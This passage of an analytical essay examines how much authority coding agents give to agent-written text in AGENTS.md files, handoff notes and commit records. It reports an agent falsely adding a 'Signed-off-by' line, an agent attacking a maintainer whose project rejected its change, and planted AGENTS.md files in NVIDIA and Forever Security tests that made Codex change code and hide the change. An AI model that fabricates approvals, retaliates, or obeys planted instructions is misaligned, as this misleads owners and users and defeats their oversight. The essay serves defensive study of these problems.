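The Linux kernel has had this problem with a more formal kind of approval. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify personally that they have the right to submit the code. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes a test in which the kernel developer Sasha Levin ran two agents without an AGENTS.md file. One of them added the line to its patch although the user hadn't signed off. After Levin added a short file that pointed to the kernel's documentation, both agents followed the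 kernel's rules. This is only one informal test, but it shows that an agent can mark a patch as approved by a person who hasn't approved it. LWN reported that Levin had stressed in an earlier kernel discussion that a language model shouldn't add this line.

To rely on line D, the new agent would need something from the user, such as a message the user typed, a setting only the user can change, or the user's own commit. The user's conduct can also count. If the user reads the handoff note every morning and tells the agent to carry on from it, over a few weeks this amounts to some endorsement of the notes in general, though not confirmation that each one is accurate.

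### Where the legal comparison fails

The Restatement's commentary on agency law says that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent in the legal sense, and is an instrument of whoever uses it. A coding agent can't consent to a relationship or owe legal duties. This does little to weaken the comparison so far, because each borrowed rule depends on what the principal said, did or knew.

A bigger problem is that apparent authority exists to protect outsiders, such as a supplier who shipped goods in good faith and should get paid. An agent that reads a handoff note has no money at stake and needs no such protection. If it relies on a false report of a permission, the user or the company suffers. So a coding agent should be stricter about a merely apparent permission than a court would be with a supplier.

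Lawyers also often treat a principal as knowing what the agent knows when they work out the principal's relations with outsiders. Under that rule, users would be treated as knowing everything in the notes their agents write, so every note would automatically meet the knowledge requirement for adoption, even though the user may not know the note exists.

People rely on an employee's word partly because an employee who invents an approval can lose their job. Nesbitt (2026), in a half-joking set of rules for AI contributors to open-source projects, observes that existing guidelines assume "the contributor could experience embarrassment". By the time somebody discovers that line D was false, the session that wrote it is over and can't be penalized.

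### Five cases

Text from the same user's earlier session is the simplest case because there is only one principal. The agent has to decide whether the text records what that person wanted. A memory note the user asked for is the user's instruction, while a note that the user "seems to like short functions" is the earlier agent's inference, although the harness loads both in the same way. Users can change their minds, so an instruction in the current session replaces either one.

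A colleague's agent is different because the colleague isn't the new agent's principal. Suppose line D came from such an agent and the colleague really did approve skipping the tests. That decision covered the colleague's own change, if the company allows such decisions at all, and the current user hasn't made it. But if the colleague's agent proposed a new rule for AGENTS.md and the team read and merged it, the rule belongs to the company, whichever agent wrote it. A colleague's text mostly gets its authority from the owner in this way, unless the colleague assigns the user's work.

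Text that an outside contributor's agent submits in a pull request has no authority in the project until the owner merges it, even if the contributor dictated every word, because the contributor has no right to set the owner's rules. The way the text reaches a reviewing agent can obscure this. In version 260.1 of systemd's *AGENTS.md*, the maintainers told agents to review each pull request in a separate working copy inside the project's folder. If a pull request changes AGENTS.md, that copy contains the contributor's version, and a harness that loads instruction files from subdirectories could give it to the reviewing agent as project guidance. The agent should treat the file as part of what it is reviewing.

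Sometimes nobody knows who is behind a contribution. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, closed a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The agent responded by publishing an attack on the maintainer's character, and its operator came forward only later. Nesbitt defines the operator of an artificial contributor as "the human, if any", on whose behalf it acts. For an agent working for the maintainer, a missing operator makes little difference to the text's authority, since even a known contributor couldn't have directed the project. But the text is weaker evidence, because there is nobody to ask about it.

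An owner who merges a change without reading it has approved it, but with little knowledge of what it contains. Suppose a developer clicks "approve" on a 3,000-line change that adds "Run the linter before committing" and "Agents may apply database migrations without asking" to AGENTS.md. (A migration changes the structure of a database and can destroy data.) The owner runs a project in which this file directs agents, and that gives both rules some authority. It is enough for the linter rule, which is harmless and which the owner would very likely accept if asked. It isn't enough for the migration rule, because that rule removes a safeguard and no person has decided to give it up.

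A line that nobody read when it was merged can gain authority over time if people on the team have edited the lines around it several times and left it alone, because somebody has probably read it by then. Its age adds no authority if nobody has opened the file since the merge.

In a repository where agents merge their own work, there may be no later approval, so the agent has to look at what the owner decided when setting up the arrangement. Suppose the owner told the agents to keep AGENTS.md up to date with build commands and lessons from failed builds. A line that records such a lesson has the owner's authority, even though the owner has never read it, because the owner authorised lines of that sort in advance. A line that lets agents skip human approval is not covered by that authorisation. The earlier agent had no permission to skip approval, so it couldn't give that permission to later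 agents.

Owners who automate this much may want their agents to work without them, and the agents can do so even in a repository full of unauthorised lines. They can still use the lines as evidence about the code and continue all the work the owner originally authorised. They can't give themselves new powers, but the owner can grant those in advance by saying so.

### Degrees of adoption

In these cases, a principal's response to the line matters much more than the fact that an agent wrote it. A principal can adopt a line to different degrees, and the table below gives examples in which the principal has the right to decide the matter.

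| What the principal did | What the next agent can take from it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the line or asked for it | It is the principal's instruction. |
| Read this line and approved it | It is as good as the principal's own. |
| Read and approved a larger change that contains the line | The principal probably accepts it, more so in AGENTS.md than in a code comment. |
| Gave agents a standing task to write lines of this sort | It has authority within the limits of the task. |
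| Merged the line without reading it, or left it in place | The principal hasn't objected. This is enough for harmless routines but not for permissions. |
| Nothing | The line has no authority, and only its evidential weight counts. |

This order is rough. Text written under a narrow standing task, such as recording build commands, may deserve more trust than a large change that someone approved while tired. However carefully a principal reads a line, approving it can't give it more authority than the principal has. A new employee who studies line D and approves it still can't waive the tests if the company requires them.

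Project policies can move text up the table. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, introduced such a policy after a rise in poor machine-written submissions. Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions* quotes the rule, which requires contributors to read and review everything a language model wrote before they ask others to review it, and says the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". If contributors comply, at least one person has read every line before a maintainer sees it, but a visiting agent can't tell from the policy alone whether anyone read a particular line.

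IONOS Cloud has an unusual rule for one of its open-source projects. The author of a commit must be the person responsible for it, and any agent that wrote code is listed only as a co-author. The exception is a commit that changes only an agent instruction file, where the agent may be the author and the person the co-author. This relaxes the rule for text that steers later agents, but the commit still names a responsible person, which is what matters most for the text's authority. The commit history also shows that an agent wrote the text.

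Authorship still matters indirectly. Reviewers may skim machine-written text, which makes their approval mean less. Who wrote a line also affects how strong it is as evidence, so an agent-written line can need more checking than a human one even after the same approval.

### When the agent works for someone else

Even when the owner has fully adopted the text, a question remains if the agent's user is an outsider. In 2026 two Linux projects began using their AGENTS.md files to expose contributions that nobody had reviewed. Churchill describes how Josephine Pfeiffer, a maintainer of NetworkManager, which handles network connections on many Linux systems, added a line requiring bots to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in any commit message, merge request description, review reply or other message they write to the project. The project's automated checks search for the word, which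 has practically no other reason to appear in a discussion of networking software.

systemd's maintainers chose a more visible marker. Under a rule in the AGENTS.md for the second release candidate of version 262, an agent that modifies a source file must add a note at the top of the README, asking the contributor to remove the line to confirm that they have reviewed the pull request. A person has to do the removing. If the note is still there when the pull request arrives, the maintainers can assume that nobody looked. The final version came out on 22 September, and Whittaker (2026), in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*, lists this "AI/LLM canary" among its additions.

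Both lines are the owner's, which puts them at the top of the table. Pfeiffer's would still be the owner's if she had asked an agent to draft it. But the agent that reads the line is working for a contributor, who may not want the project to know that an agent wrote the message.

Unless the user has said otherwise, the user's request covers following the project's conditions for contributions. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and submit the fix wants the project to accept it, so the agent has reason to meet those conditions. The owner has the right to set them but little authority beyond that. Some owners claim more. *Contribution Guidelines for AI Coding Agents*, one project's AGENTS.md, applies to "any automation acting on a contributor's behalf". The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, offers them a template that opens with "These rules bind you" and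 forbids agents to post, merge or release anything themselves. It makes sense to read such lines as conditions for contributing. A project can require a label on machine-written messages because it decides what to merge, but that doesn't give it the right to make a visitor's agent upload the visitor's command history.

Apache's reason for addressing the agent directly is that telling the human to review doesn't stop the agent from posting. In the kernel debate that LWN covered, the developer Vlastimil Babka wanted the community to settle the rules for humans before configuring the tools. That order helps here because, if a disclosure rule already applies to human contributors, a contributor's agent that follows the matching line in AGENTS.md is helping its user do what the user had to do anyway.

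The user's and the repository owner's interests diverge when the user would rather hide the agent's involvement. Contributors to Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, discussed this in *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), a proposal to add such a file. One concern was that agents would add disclosure tags their users hadn't intended. The participant maflcko answered that people who don't want to disclose their use of AI but fail to read their own submission are at fault.

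That seems fair to the user, who is responsible for the submission, but it leaves open what the agent should do. In law, an agent owes its principal loyalty and has to pass on information the principal would want. A coding agent that inserts "biblioklept", the word the project requires in machine-written messages, without telling its user is informing on that user. If it leaves the word out without telling the user, it is misleading the owner on behalf of someone who never asked it to. It can avoid both by including the word and telling the user why.

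This partly defeats the trap, because a user who reads the agent's report can delete the word. But the trap is meant for people who read nothing, and it will still catch them.

If the user asks the agent to take the word out and hide that it wrote the message, the agent should refuse to hide it. The user has no right to mislead the owner about something the project requires contributors to disclose, and so can't authorise an agent to do it. The objection that the trap is itself a trick, and that people needn't put a nonsense word in messages sent under their own name, has some merit. The agent can offer to replace the word with a plain sentence saying that it wrote the message, and warn the user that the project's checks look for the specific word. The user can also write the message without the agent.

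Under systemd's note, the agent has to add the line and then leave it alone. A person deletes the line to state that they have reviewed the change. If an agent deletes it while tidying the README before submitting, it makes that statement for someone who may not have looked, which is the same mistake as adding a "Signed-off-by" line. If the user says they have read everything, the agent can point out the line and let them delete it.

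A repository owner's texts can contradict each other. In version 260.1, systemd's AGENTS.md required contributors to disclose AI use in commit messages and gave as an example a "Co-developed-by" line with the model's name. The same file refers agents to the contributing guide, which forbids crediting AI tools as co-authors or in any way that suggests ownership. An agent may therefore break the guide by including the line, or break the disclosure rule by leaving it out. LLVM's policy suggests "Assisted-by" followed by the tool's name, which discloses the tool without making it an author. An agent contributing to systemd could use that wording and tell its user why, so that the user can ask the maintainers if it matters.

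## Finding out who wrote a line and who approved it

A line's authority depends mostly on what a principal did with it, which the agent that finds the line usually didn't see. The agent has to rely on *provenance*, the record of who wrote a text, when, from what source and with whose approval. Git keeps every commit, and the website that hosts the project, often GitHub, keeps the reviews and the discussion. Both are older than coding agents, and their records name the account that submitted a text, which used to be a good guide to who wrote it.

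### Author, committer and blame

Each commit names an *author*, who made the change, and a *committer*, who added it to the history. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that somebody else emailed. Git copies both names from settings on the computer where the commit happens and doesn't check them, so anyone can enter any name. An agent on a developer's laptop uses the developer's Git settings. Unless the tool changes them, its commits name the developer as the author of text the developer may never have seen.

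The `git blame` command shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. The author's name is often less useful than the commit message and the other changes in that commit, which indicate what the author was working on and so help an agent judge whether the author was in a position to know if the line was correct.

The last change to a line may have nothing to do with its content. If a developer runs a formatter that re-indents the payment module, blame attributes every re-indented line to that developer on that day. If a person fixes a typo in a sentence an agent wrote, blame attributes the whole line to the person. When an agent commits everything in the folder, including a paragraph the developer has just typed by hand, blame attributes that paragraph to the agent.

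Git can correct for some of this. Blame has options to ignore changes in spacing, follow lines that moved from another file, and skip commits that the project has listed as bulk reformatting. An agent can also search the history for the commit that first added a phrase, and should do so before drawing conclusions from a line's age.

A *squash merge* makes it harder to tell who wrote a line, because the hosting site combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Forty commits by a person and two agents become a single commit with one main author and one date. GitHub normally puts the pull request's number in the new commit's title, and an agent can use it to look up the original commits if it has access to GitHub, but not if it has only a copy of the repository.

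### Marks left by coding tools

Many coding tools mark their commits. The most familiar mark is a *co-author trailer*, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Claude Code adds this trailer by default, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used it to collect 7.8 million commits.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found that other tools leave different marks or none. Some agents commit from their own accounts. Aider, an open-source agent, adds its name in brackets after the developer's. In the December 2024 data, 28,909 projects had a configuration file for the coding tool Cursor, but the researchers found no commits marked as Cursor's.

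An agent that checks only the author field will miss most marks left by coding agents. In data up to autumn 2025, searching for Claude's own account found 28,154 commits, and also searching for trailers and similar messages raised the total to 850,157. Squash merges remove many marks. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with Codex's mark, although Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset. They attribute the gap to squash merging.

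A commit trailer is ordinary text that anyone can type, delete or copy. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists about 2.7 million GitHub matches for the email address in Claude's usual trailer, 2,300 for a slightly different address and 314 for a third. The trailers with the two rarer addresses look as if a model or a person typed them from memory.

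Users can also switch trailers off. Robbes and colleagues saw instruction files that told agents never to sign commits, and more than 40% of the projects with other signs of agent use had no agent mark in any commit. Among repositories with rules for commit messages, Zarzycki found that 7.5% forbid crediting an AI tool, while only 59 repositories require it.

A missing agent mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. A mark is better evidence that an agent took part, but it doesn't identify which lines the agent wrote. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, they had to separate commits that an agent wrote from commits that a person wrote with the agent's trailer attached. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of whether agents follow instruction files, sorts its attributions into two levels of confidence because the signals vary so much between tools.

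### Signatures, approvals and code owners

A developer can sign a commit with a private cryptographic key. The signature shows that somebody with access to the key signed the commit and that its content hasn't changed since, but not that the key's owner read it. If the key is unlocked on the machine where the agent works, the agent's commits are signed with it too. When GitHub creates a squash commit, it signs with its own key, which only confirms that the merge happened on GitHub.

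Pull-request approvals are closer to what the agent needs, because they record a decision, along with the reviewer, the time and the version of the change. However, the hosting site stores them outside git, and the agent needs permission to read them. The contributor may also have added commits after the approval, and the project's settings determine whether the approval then lapses. Some projects let agents review, so the approving account may not belong to a person.

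An approval doesn't show which lines the reviewer read, but the agent can look for clues. If someone approved a 3,000-line change four minutes after it was opened, probably nobody read it carefully. A reviewer's comment on the line, such as a request to reword it, is the best available evidence that a person read it and let it stay.

A code-owner file lists who is responsible for which parts of a project. GitHub asks them to review any change to their files, and the project can require their approval before merging. If that requirement covered AGENTS.md when a line was added, somebody with the right to set rules approved the change. The agent can't assume this if the project only requests the review or began requiring approval after the line was added. Requiring a code owner's approval is probably the easiest step a team can take to give its instruction file clear authority, though it doesn't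 ensure that anybody reads the changes carefully.

Agent memory is outside the repository and has none of these records. Claude Code puts a "modified" time in the memory files Claude writes. This time records when Claude last wrote the file, though Anthropic describes it as showing how current the fact is. If Claude tidies up an old note that permits skipping tests, the note gets a new date although nobody has renewed the permission.

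### How much agents write and how often anyone revises it

The best figures on agent authorship come from Zarzycki's census of popular projects. Of the 106,279 commits that touched instruction files, 24.5% have an agent's mark. Agent-marked commits created 17.7% of the instruction sets (a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together), and 41.7% of the sets have had at least one such commit. The true shares are probably higher, because the marks are easily lost.

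Agent marks are much rarer in commits generally. Khosravani and Mockus studied projects with at least one agent-marked commit and found that, excluding conventional bots, marked commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The two studies cover different projects, but an agent that opens an instruction file should think it quite likely that another agent wrote some of it.

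Estimates of how often people revise these files differ widely. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies, 196 of which had adopted AI configuration files, and found that 73.8% of those files never changed after the commit that added them. The figure covers tool settings and reusable commands as well as instruction files. The repository histories end in February 2026, so files added shortly before then had little time to change.

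Zarzycki found nearly the reverse, with 81.8% of instruction sets edited after creation. Shanto and colleagues' result falls in between. In a dataset of pull requests by agents, 40.4% of 448 instruction files had only one recorded modification, though they warn that a single modification doesn't show a file is out of date.

The two studies counted different kinds of files in different kinds of projects, which explains much of the gap. Zarzycki counted the main instruction files of popular, active public projects, where many people have a reason to correct a wrong line. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted every kind of AI configuration file in private company projects, and a command that one developer saved last year may never need a change. For a small company like the one with the invoicing service, their figure is probably the better starting assumption.

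An edit to a file doesn't mean that anyone reconsidered a particular line in it. Someone who adds a test command at the bottom of AGENTS.md may not look at the top. The typical file in Shanto and colleagues' data had a single contributor, so an agent shouldn't assume that a team has reviewed a line just because the file has a history.

### The records behind lines A to D

If the new agent in the invoicing service looks up who wrote and approved each of the four lines, the records help most with lines A and B, which depend partly on facts about the code and the payment provider.

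Git blame attributes line A, "Store amounts as floating-point numbers", to a June 2026 commit by a developer called Ines, but that commit is titled "Format Markdown files". A search for the phrase shows that it first appeared in November 2025, when a commit with Claude's trailer added the whole of AGENTS.md. The line is therefore older than the March 2026 conversion to whole cents, so it wasn't written to reverse that change. It probably describes the code an agent found when it wrote the file. A colleague approved the pull request that added AGENTS.md, but the approval covered the whole file rather than this line in particular. The agent can store the refund in cents with some confidence.

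Tracing Line B, the warning about the retry limit, leads to another formatting commit and then to a squash merge from February titled "Handle provider timeouts". The merge's author is a developer called Marek and it has no trailer, so it's unclear from the commit whether Marek or an agent wrote the comment. The pull request on GitHub still lists the original commits, one of which is titled "Stop at 3 retries after yesterday's block". This suggests the writer had just dealt with a real block, which supports the warning whoever wrote it. But the provider may have changed its rules since February, and the repository can't show that.

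Line C, "Next, drop the table invoices_old", came from a commit that was pushed straight to the main branch without a pull request, so there is no approval to find. The commit has an agent's trailer but lists Marek as author, because the agent was running on his laptop. These records show roughly when the line appeared and that an agent was probably involved, but not whether Marek asked for the list or wanted the table dropped. An agent that treats the author field as a signature would conclude, without enough evidence, that he had ordered the deletion.

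Git has no record of line D, "The user approved skipping the tests here", because the project's settings exclude handoff notes from commits. Robbes and colleagues estimate that about 20% of projects with agent guidance or configuration files keep all of them out of the repository. The handoff file's date on disk shows at best when the file was last edited.

Committing the note would have made it more misleading, because Git would then name Marek as the author of a sentence about his own approval, as if he had confirmed it. The record would be the same if the agent had misread him. Only the conversation could show whether he approved, and it may no longer exist, because Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory notes.

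### How copied text rises in rank

Models are trained to rank instructions above tool output. Xu and Wu explain that this protects agents from commands planted in web pages and files. But a text's label depends on how it reaches the model, so an agent can accidentally undo this protection by copying text from one place to another.

| What happens | Text | How an agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a forum page. | Turning off certificate checks fixed it for me. | Tool output |
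| It reports to its user. | I turned off certificate checks, as recommended. | Its own earlier message |
| It saves the lesson in AGENTS.md. | Turn off certificate checks when building. | In the next Codex session, in the user role |

Certificate checks confirm that a download comes from the right server, so any later agent that follows the last line will drop a safeguard. Nobody intended this. The forum user described a single experience, and the agent turned it into a recommendation and then into a rule, losing the source along the way. Anyone who runs blame on the line will find a commit with the developer's name, because the repository has no record of the text before the agent copied it in.

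Some products routinely copy instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's /init command reads instruction files written for other tools, such as Cursor, and puts the relevant parts into CLAUDE.md. Git blame then dates those rules to the day someone ran the command, even though they may be years old. Other software writes into instruction files directly. Zarzycki found 93 instruction sets with a block that a framework or tool had inserted. In 44 of them, the block came from the development server of Next.js, a web framework. It usefully warned models that the framework might differ from what they had learned in training, but nobody on the project wrote it.

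Text can also gain authority without being saved in a file. If an agent pastes a sentence from a web page into the task it writes for a subagent, the subagent receives that sentence as part of its instructions.

An attacker can exploit the same difference in rank. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team built a malicious library and used it in a small project. While Codex worked on the project, the library created an AGENTS.md with instructions to make an unwanted change to the program and omit it from its reports. Codex followed the instructions. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency.

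OpenAI has a point, because a library that can write AGENTS.md can already run code on the machine and could change the program itself. But the test also shows that an AGENTS.md in the top folder may not come from the repository owner. This one appeared during the session, and nobody had committed it. An agent or harness could have found that out with a single git command before treating the file as the project's rules.

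In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported a case that involved no project. It had found an AGENTS.md on a customer's computer that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and nobody knew how it had got there. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that a website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval. When the researchers ran Codex in the folder, it carried out the file's harmful instruction in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. Claude Code complied about half the time with a different file, which the researchers had written.

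The two files contained different instructions, so these rates are not a fair ranking of the products. They also come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. Even so, the rates are too high to dismiss.

Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, but the downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and that trust extends to files that arrive later. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. This seems too generous to the companies. A downloads folder normally has no git history, so a file in it has no recorded author or reviewer, and a harness can check for that. Refusing every uncommitted instruction file would break the setups of people who deliberately keep theirs out of git, but asking the user once about each new file would not.

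### Carrying provenance with the text

Because the records are so easy to lose, there are several ideas for attaching provenance to the text itself. The simplest is a label such as "inferred by an agent from the code, March 2026". It adds only a few words and stays with the text if an agent copies the whole line.

Anyone can write a label, so the next agent shouldn't believe all labels equally. "Inferred by an agent" is more believable than "Approved by the user" because it lowers a line's authority, so hardly anyone has a reason to fake it. "Approved by the user" raises a line's authority and is just a shorter version of line D. Courts similarly give more credence to a statement that goes against the speaker's own interest.

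The label also has to be in text that reaches the model. An HTML comment keeps the label out of the formatted document, but Claude Code removes comments that stand as separate blocks in CLAUDE.md before passing the text to the model. The agent usually wouldn't see a label in such a comment, though people who open the file would. A label in ordinary text reaches the agent and takes up a little space in the context window in every session.

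Signatures are harder to fake. A repository owner could sign AGENTS.md, and the harness could load the file as instructions only if the signature matched, and as information otherwise. That would have kept the planted files in both security cases out of the agent's instructions, provided the agent couldn't reach the key, for example because it was on a device the owner has to touch. A signature wouldn't reveal that line A is out of date, since the owner could have signed it in November and it has been false since March. Every edit also requires a new signature, and an owner who has to sign ten times a day will soon sign without reading. Signing makes sense for an instruction file that few people edit, but little sense for code comments and task lists.

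A link to the approving message would help most with line D, because the next agent could read what the user wrote and see what "here" meant. But it is hard to find something durable to link to. Claude Code's transcripts expire. Codex's pull requests link to detailed records of its work, but Robbes and colleagues note that these require a login to OpenAI's servers. Users also may not want colleagues to read their conversations. A comment on the pull request lasts longer, but an agent that uses the developer's GitHub account can post one in the developer's name.

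The harness can keep this record better than the model can, because it can identify which messages the person typed. It could save the user's exact message alongside any note that reports a permission, in a place the agent can't edit. Without this feature, the earlier agent can still quote the user. Suppose it had written in the handoff note that Marek said "fine, skip them for this one" about the rounding fix. The new agent couldn't verify the quotation, but it wouldn't need to, because the approval wouldn't cover the refund endpoint even if it were genuine.

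## What the developers' published rules say

When the records don't show who is responsible for a line, what the agent does with it depends largely on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) both describe how the companies' models should behave, including whose instructions count.

Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft don't appear to publish comparable rules on which text in a project may direct a model. xAI has published the system prompts of its Grok models, but those are instructions for particular products. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* names only one parallel to OpenAI's latest guidelines, Anthropic's.

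### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's rules grew out of work on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model will read. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed that a model should rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool output last. Such a ranking, called an *instruction hierarchy*, determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict.

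"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which instructions of different rank agreed or conflicted. For the examples of agreement, OpenAI split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces and spread them over messages of different rank, and the model learned to follow all of them. In the examples of conflict, the model learned to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. For web pages and tool results, OpenAI made the simplifying assumption that the model should ignore every instruction found there.

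After training, the model scored 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt. It also improved by more than 30% against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules), which the training hadn't covered. However, it refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

The assumption about tool results suits a chatbot that reads web pages, because users rarely want it to follow instructions on those pages. It doesn't suit a coding agent, because most comments that programmers leave for each other reach the agent as tool output, including Line B, the warning about the retry limit. An agent that ignored all these comments would be safe from planted ones, but it would also miss Line B and get the company blocked by its payment provider.

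OpenAI followed this work with *IH-Challenge* (2026), a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each task pairs a simple instruction from a higher-ranked source, such as "answer only yes or no", with a lower-ranked message designed to make the model break it. Because the instructions are simple, a short program can grade the answers, and a model can't score well by refusing everything. Training on these tasks raised GPT-5 mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

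Both training sets concern conflicts between two instructions. Line A, "Store amounts as floating-point numbers", conflicts with the database, not with the request for a refund endpoint, and the database isn't part of the hierarchy. A model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly can therefore still follow Line A and send the customer the wrong refund, 20 cents.

### The Model Spec's levels of authority

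OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction one of five levels of authority and ranks some text below all of them.

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies that nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | Rules that only OpenAI can set, in the Spec or in system messages |
| Developer | Instructions from customers who build on OpenAI's models, and some defaults in the Spec |
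| User | Instructions from end users, and defaults that a user or developer can explicitly override |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override, for example the user's history |
| No authority | The model's own messages, tool output, and quoted or untrusted text in any message |

The model first collects every instruction that might apply, from the Spec and from unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that it suspects are mistaken. It doesn't collect instructions from text without authority unless an instruction with authority delegates authority to that text.

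Line A therefore counts as a user instruction when Codex loads AGENTS.md, but has no authority of its own when the agent prints the same file with a shell command. The user label is weak evidence that a user wrote the line, because OpenAI uses that role both for input from end users and as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

The rule about quoted text covers text in XML and other data formats, even inside a user message. Read literally, it means a harness would remove the authority of AGENTS.md by wrapping the file in XML tags. OpenAI presumably doesn't want that result, and the levels alone can't fully determine how much authority project files have.

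### Implicit delegation and the four-way test

The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), published in May 2024, gave instructions found in a repository no authority by default. The essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the rule that instructions in attachments and tool outputs "MUST be treated as information", unless explicit instructions in unquoted text override this. A user who wanted the agent to follow the project's README would have had to say so. OpenAI changed this in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), models may now sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when this matches what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects.

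In the Spec's coding example, a user asks for a feature, and OpenAI expects the model to follow instructions in AGENTS or README files and in relevant code comments. Those instructions get their authority from the user's request, and the passage doesn't mention the repository owner.

Since tool output can also contain irrelevant or malicious instructions, the Spec gives the model a test with four outcomes:

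- If an instruction is clearly unrelated to the task, the model ignores it.
- If it is clearly intended and low-risk, the model follows it.
- If it might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model asks.
- Otherwise the model proceeds on its best guess, and prominently states the assumption and its uncertainty in the final answer.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model should judge how relevant instructions in tool output are by considering which tool call produced the text, how far to trust that source, and how much the user probably knows about the instructions and controls them. OpenAI ranks an AGENTS.md "checked into the current directory" above a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and gives no trust to a random web page.

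That comparison changes both the file's name and its location, so it doesn't show which one matters. Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md and ran Codex on it in a downloads folder. OpenAI's reasons suggest that location matters more. A user has some control over what gets committed to a project but much less over what a website saves to the downloads folder, and anyone can choose a file name. An agent can also use git to verify whether a file is "checked into" a repository.

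Delegation can be partial. In one of the Spec's examples, a shop's developer passes along a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each message and whatever shipping discount the customer wants. The model adds the thank-you and refuses the discount. In another example, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on the company wiki, but someone has tampered with the page. When the model reaches an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication, it should stop and ask, even though the user explicitly told it to follow the page. The second example is easy to extend to a line in AGENTS.md that tells an agent to turn off certificate checks.

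None of the test's outcomes requires the agent to check whether the instruction is true. Line A passes easily because it is in a committed AGENTS.md, it concerns amounts of money in a task about refunds, and storing a number in one format or another doesn't look risky. An agent that applies the test quickly will class the line as clearly intended and follow it. Elsewhere, the Spec says that a model should set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken, but the agent has to look at the database before it can become suspicious. OpenAI wrote the test with malicious and irrelevant instructions in mind, but line A is relevant and was written in good faith.

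### Permissions and the scope of autonomy

For line D, "The user approved skipping the tests here", the October 2025 edition's rules on autonomy matter more. A model that acts on its own must stay within a *scope of autonomy*, an understanding shared with the user about what it may do, at what cost, and when it has to stop and ask. Only the original user or developer can widen that scope, and an earlier agent's note isn't an approval from either.

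The Spec also requires every scope to have a time limit, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new one. Probably few teams run coding agents this strictly. If they did, an approval from an earlier session would normally have lapsed, and nobody would need to work out what "here" meant.

OpenAI also recommends recording scopes in a structured form that the platform can validate and enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Such a record is close to what line D lacks, and would also show when the user's agreement ends.

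An agent that delegates must make sure that its subagents, and their subagents, work within the same scope. The rule covers subagents working on the same task, but the reason for it applies equally to a successor agent.

### The October 2026 edition

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the latest revision because models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address, and need to understand people's intentions as well as their words. The new edition groups the rules under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent.

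Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The levels in the table are therefore still a good guide, although the finer wording on project files may have changed. The 2025 edition tells each model to follow the version it was trained on and to ignore earlier, later and alternative ones, so earlier editions still apply to models trained on them. Under that rule, a repository file that claims to be an updated Model Spec has no authority.

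One change to OpenAI's rules could affect repository text. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's changelog, that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. It used to be a root rule, which nobody could override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

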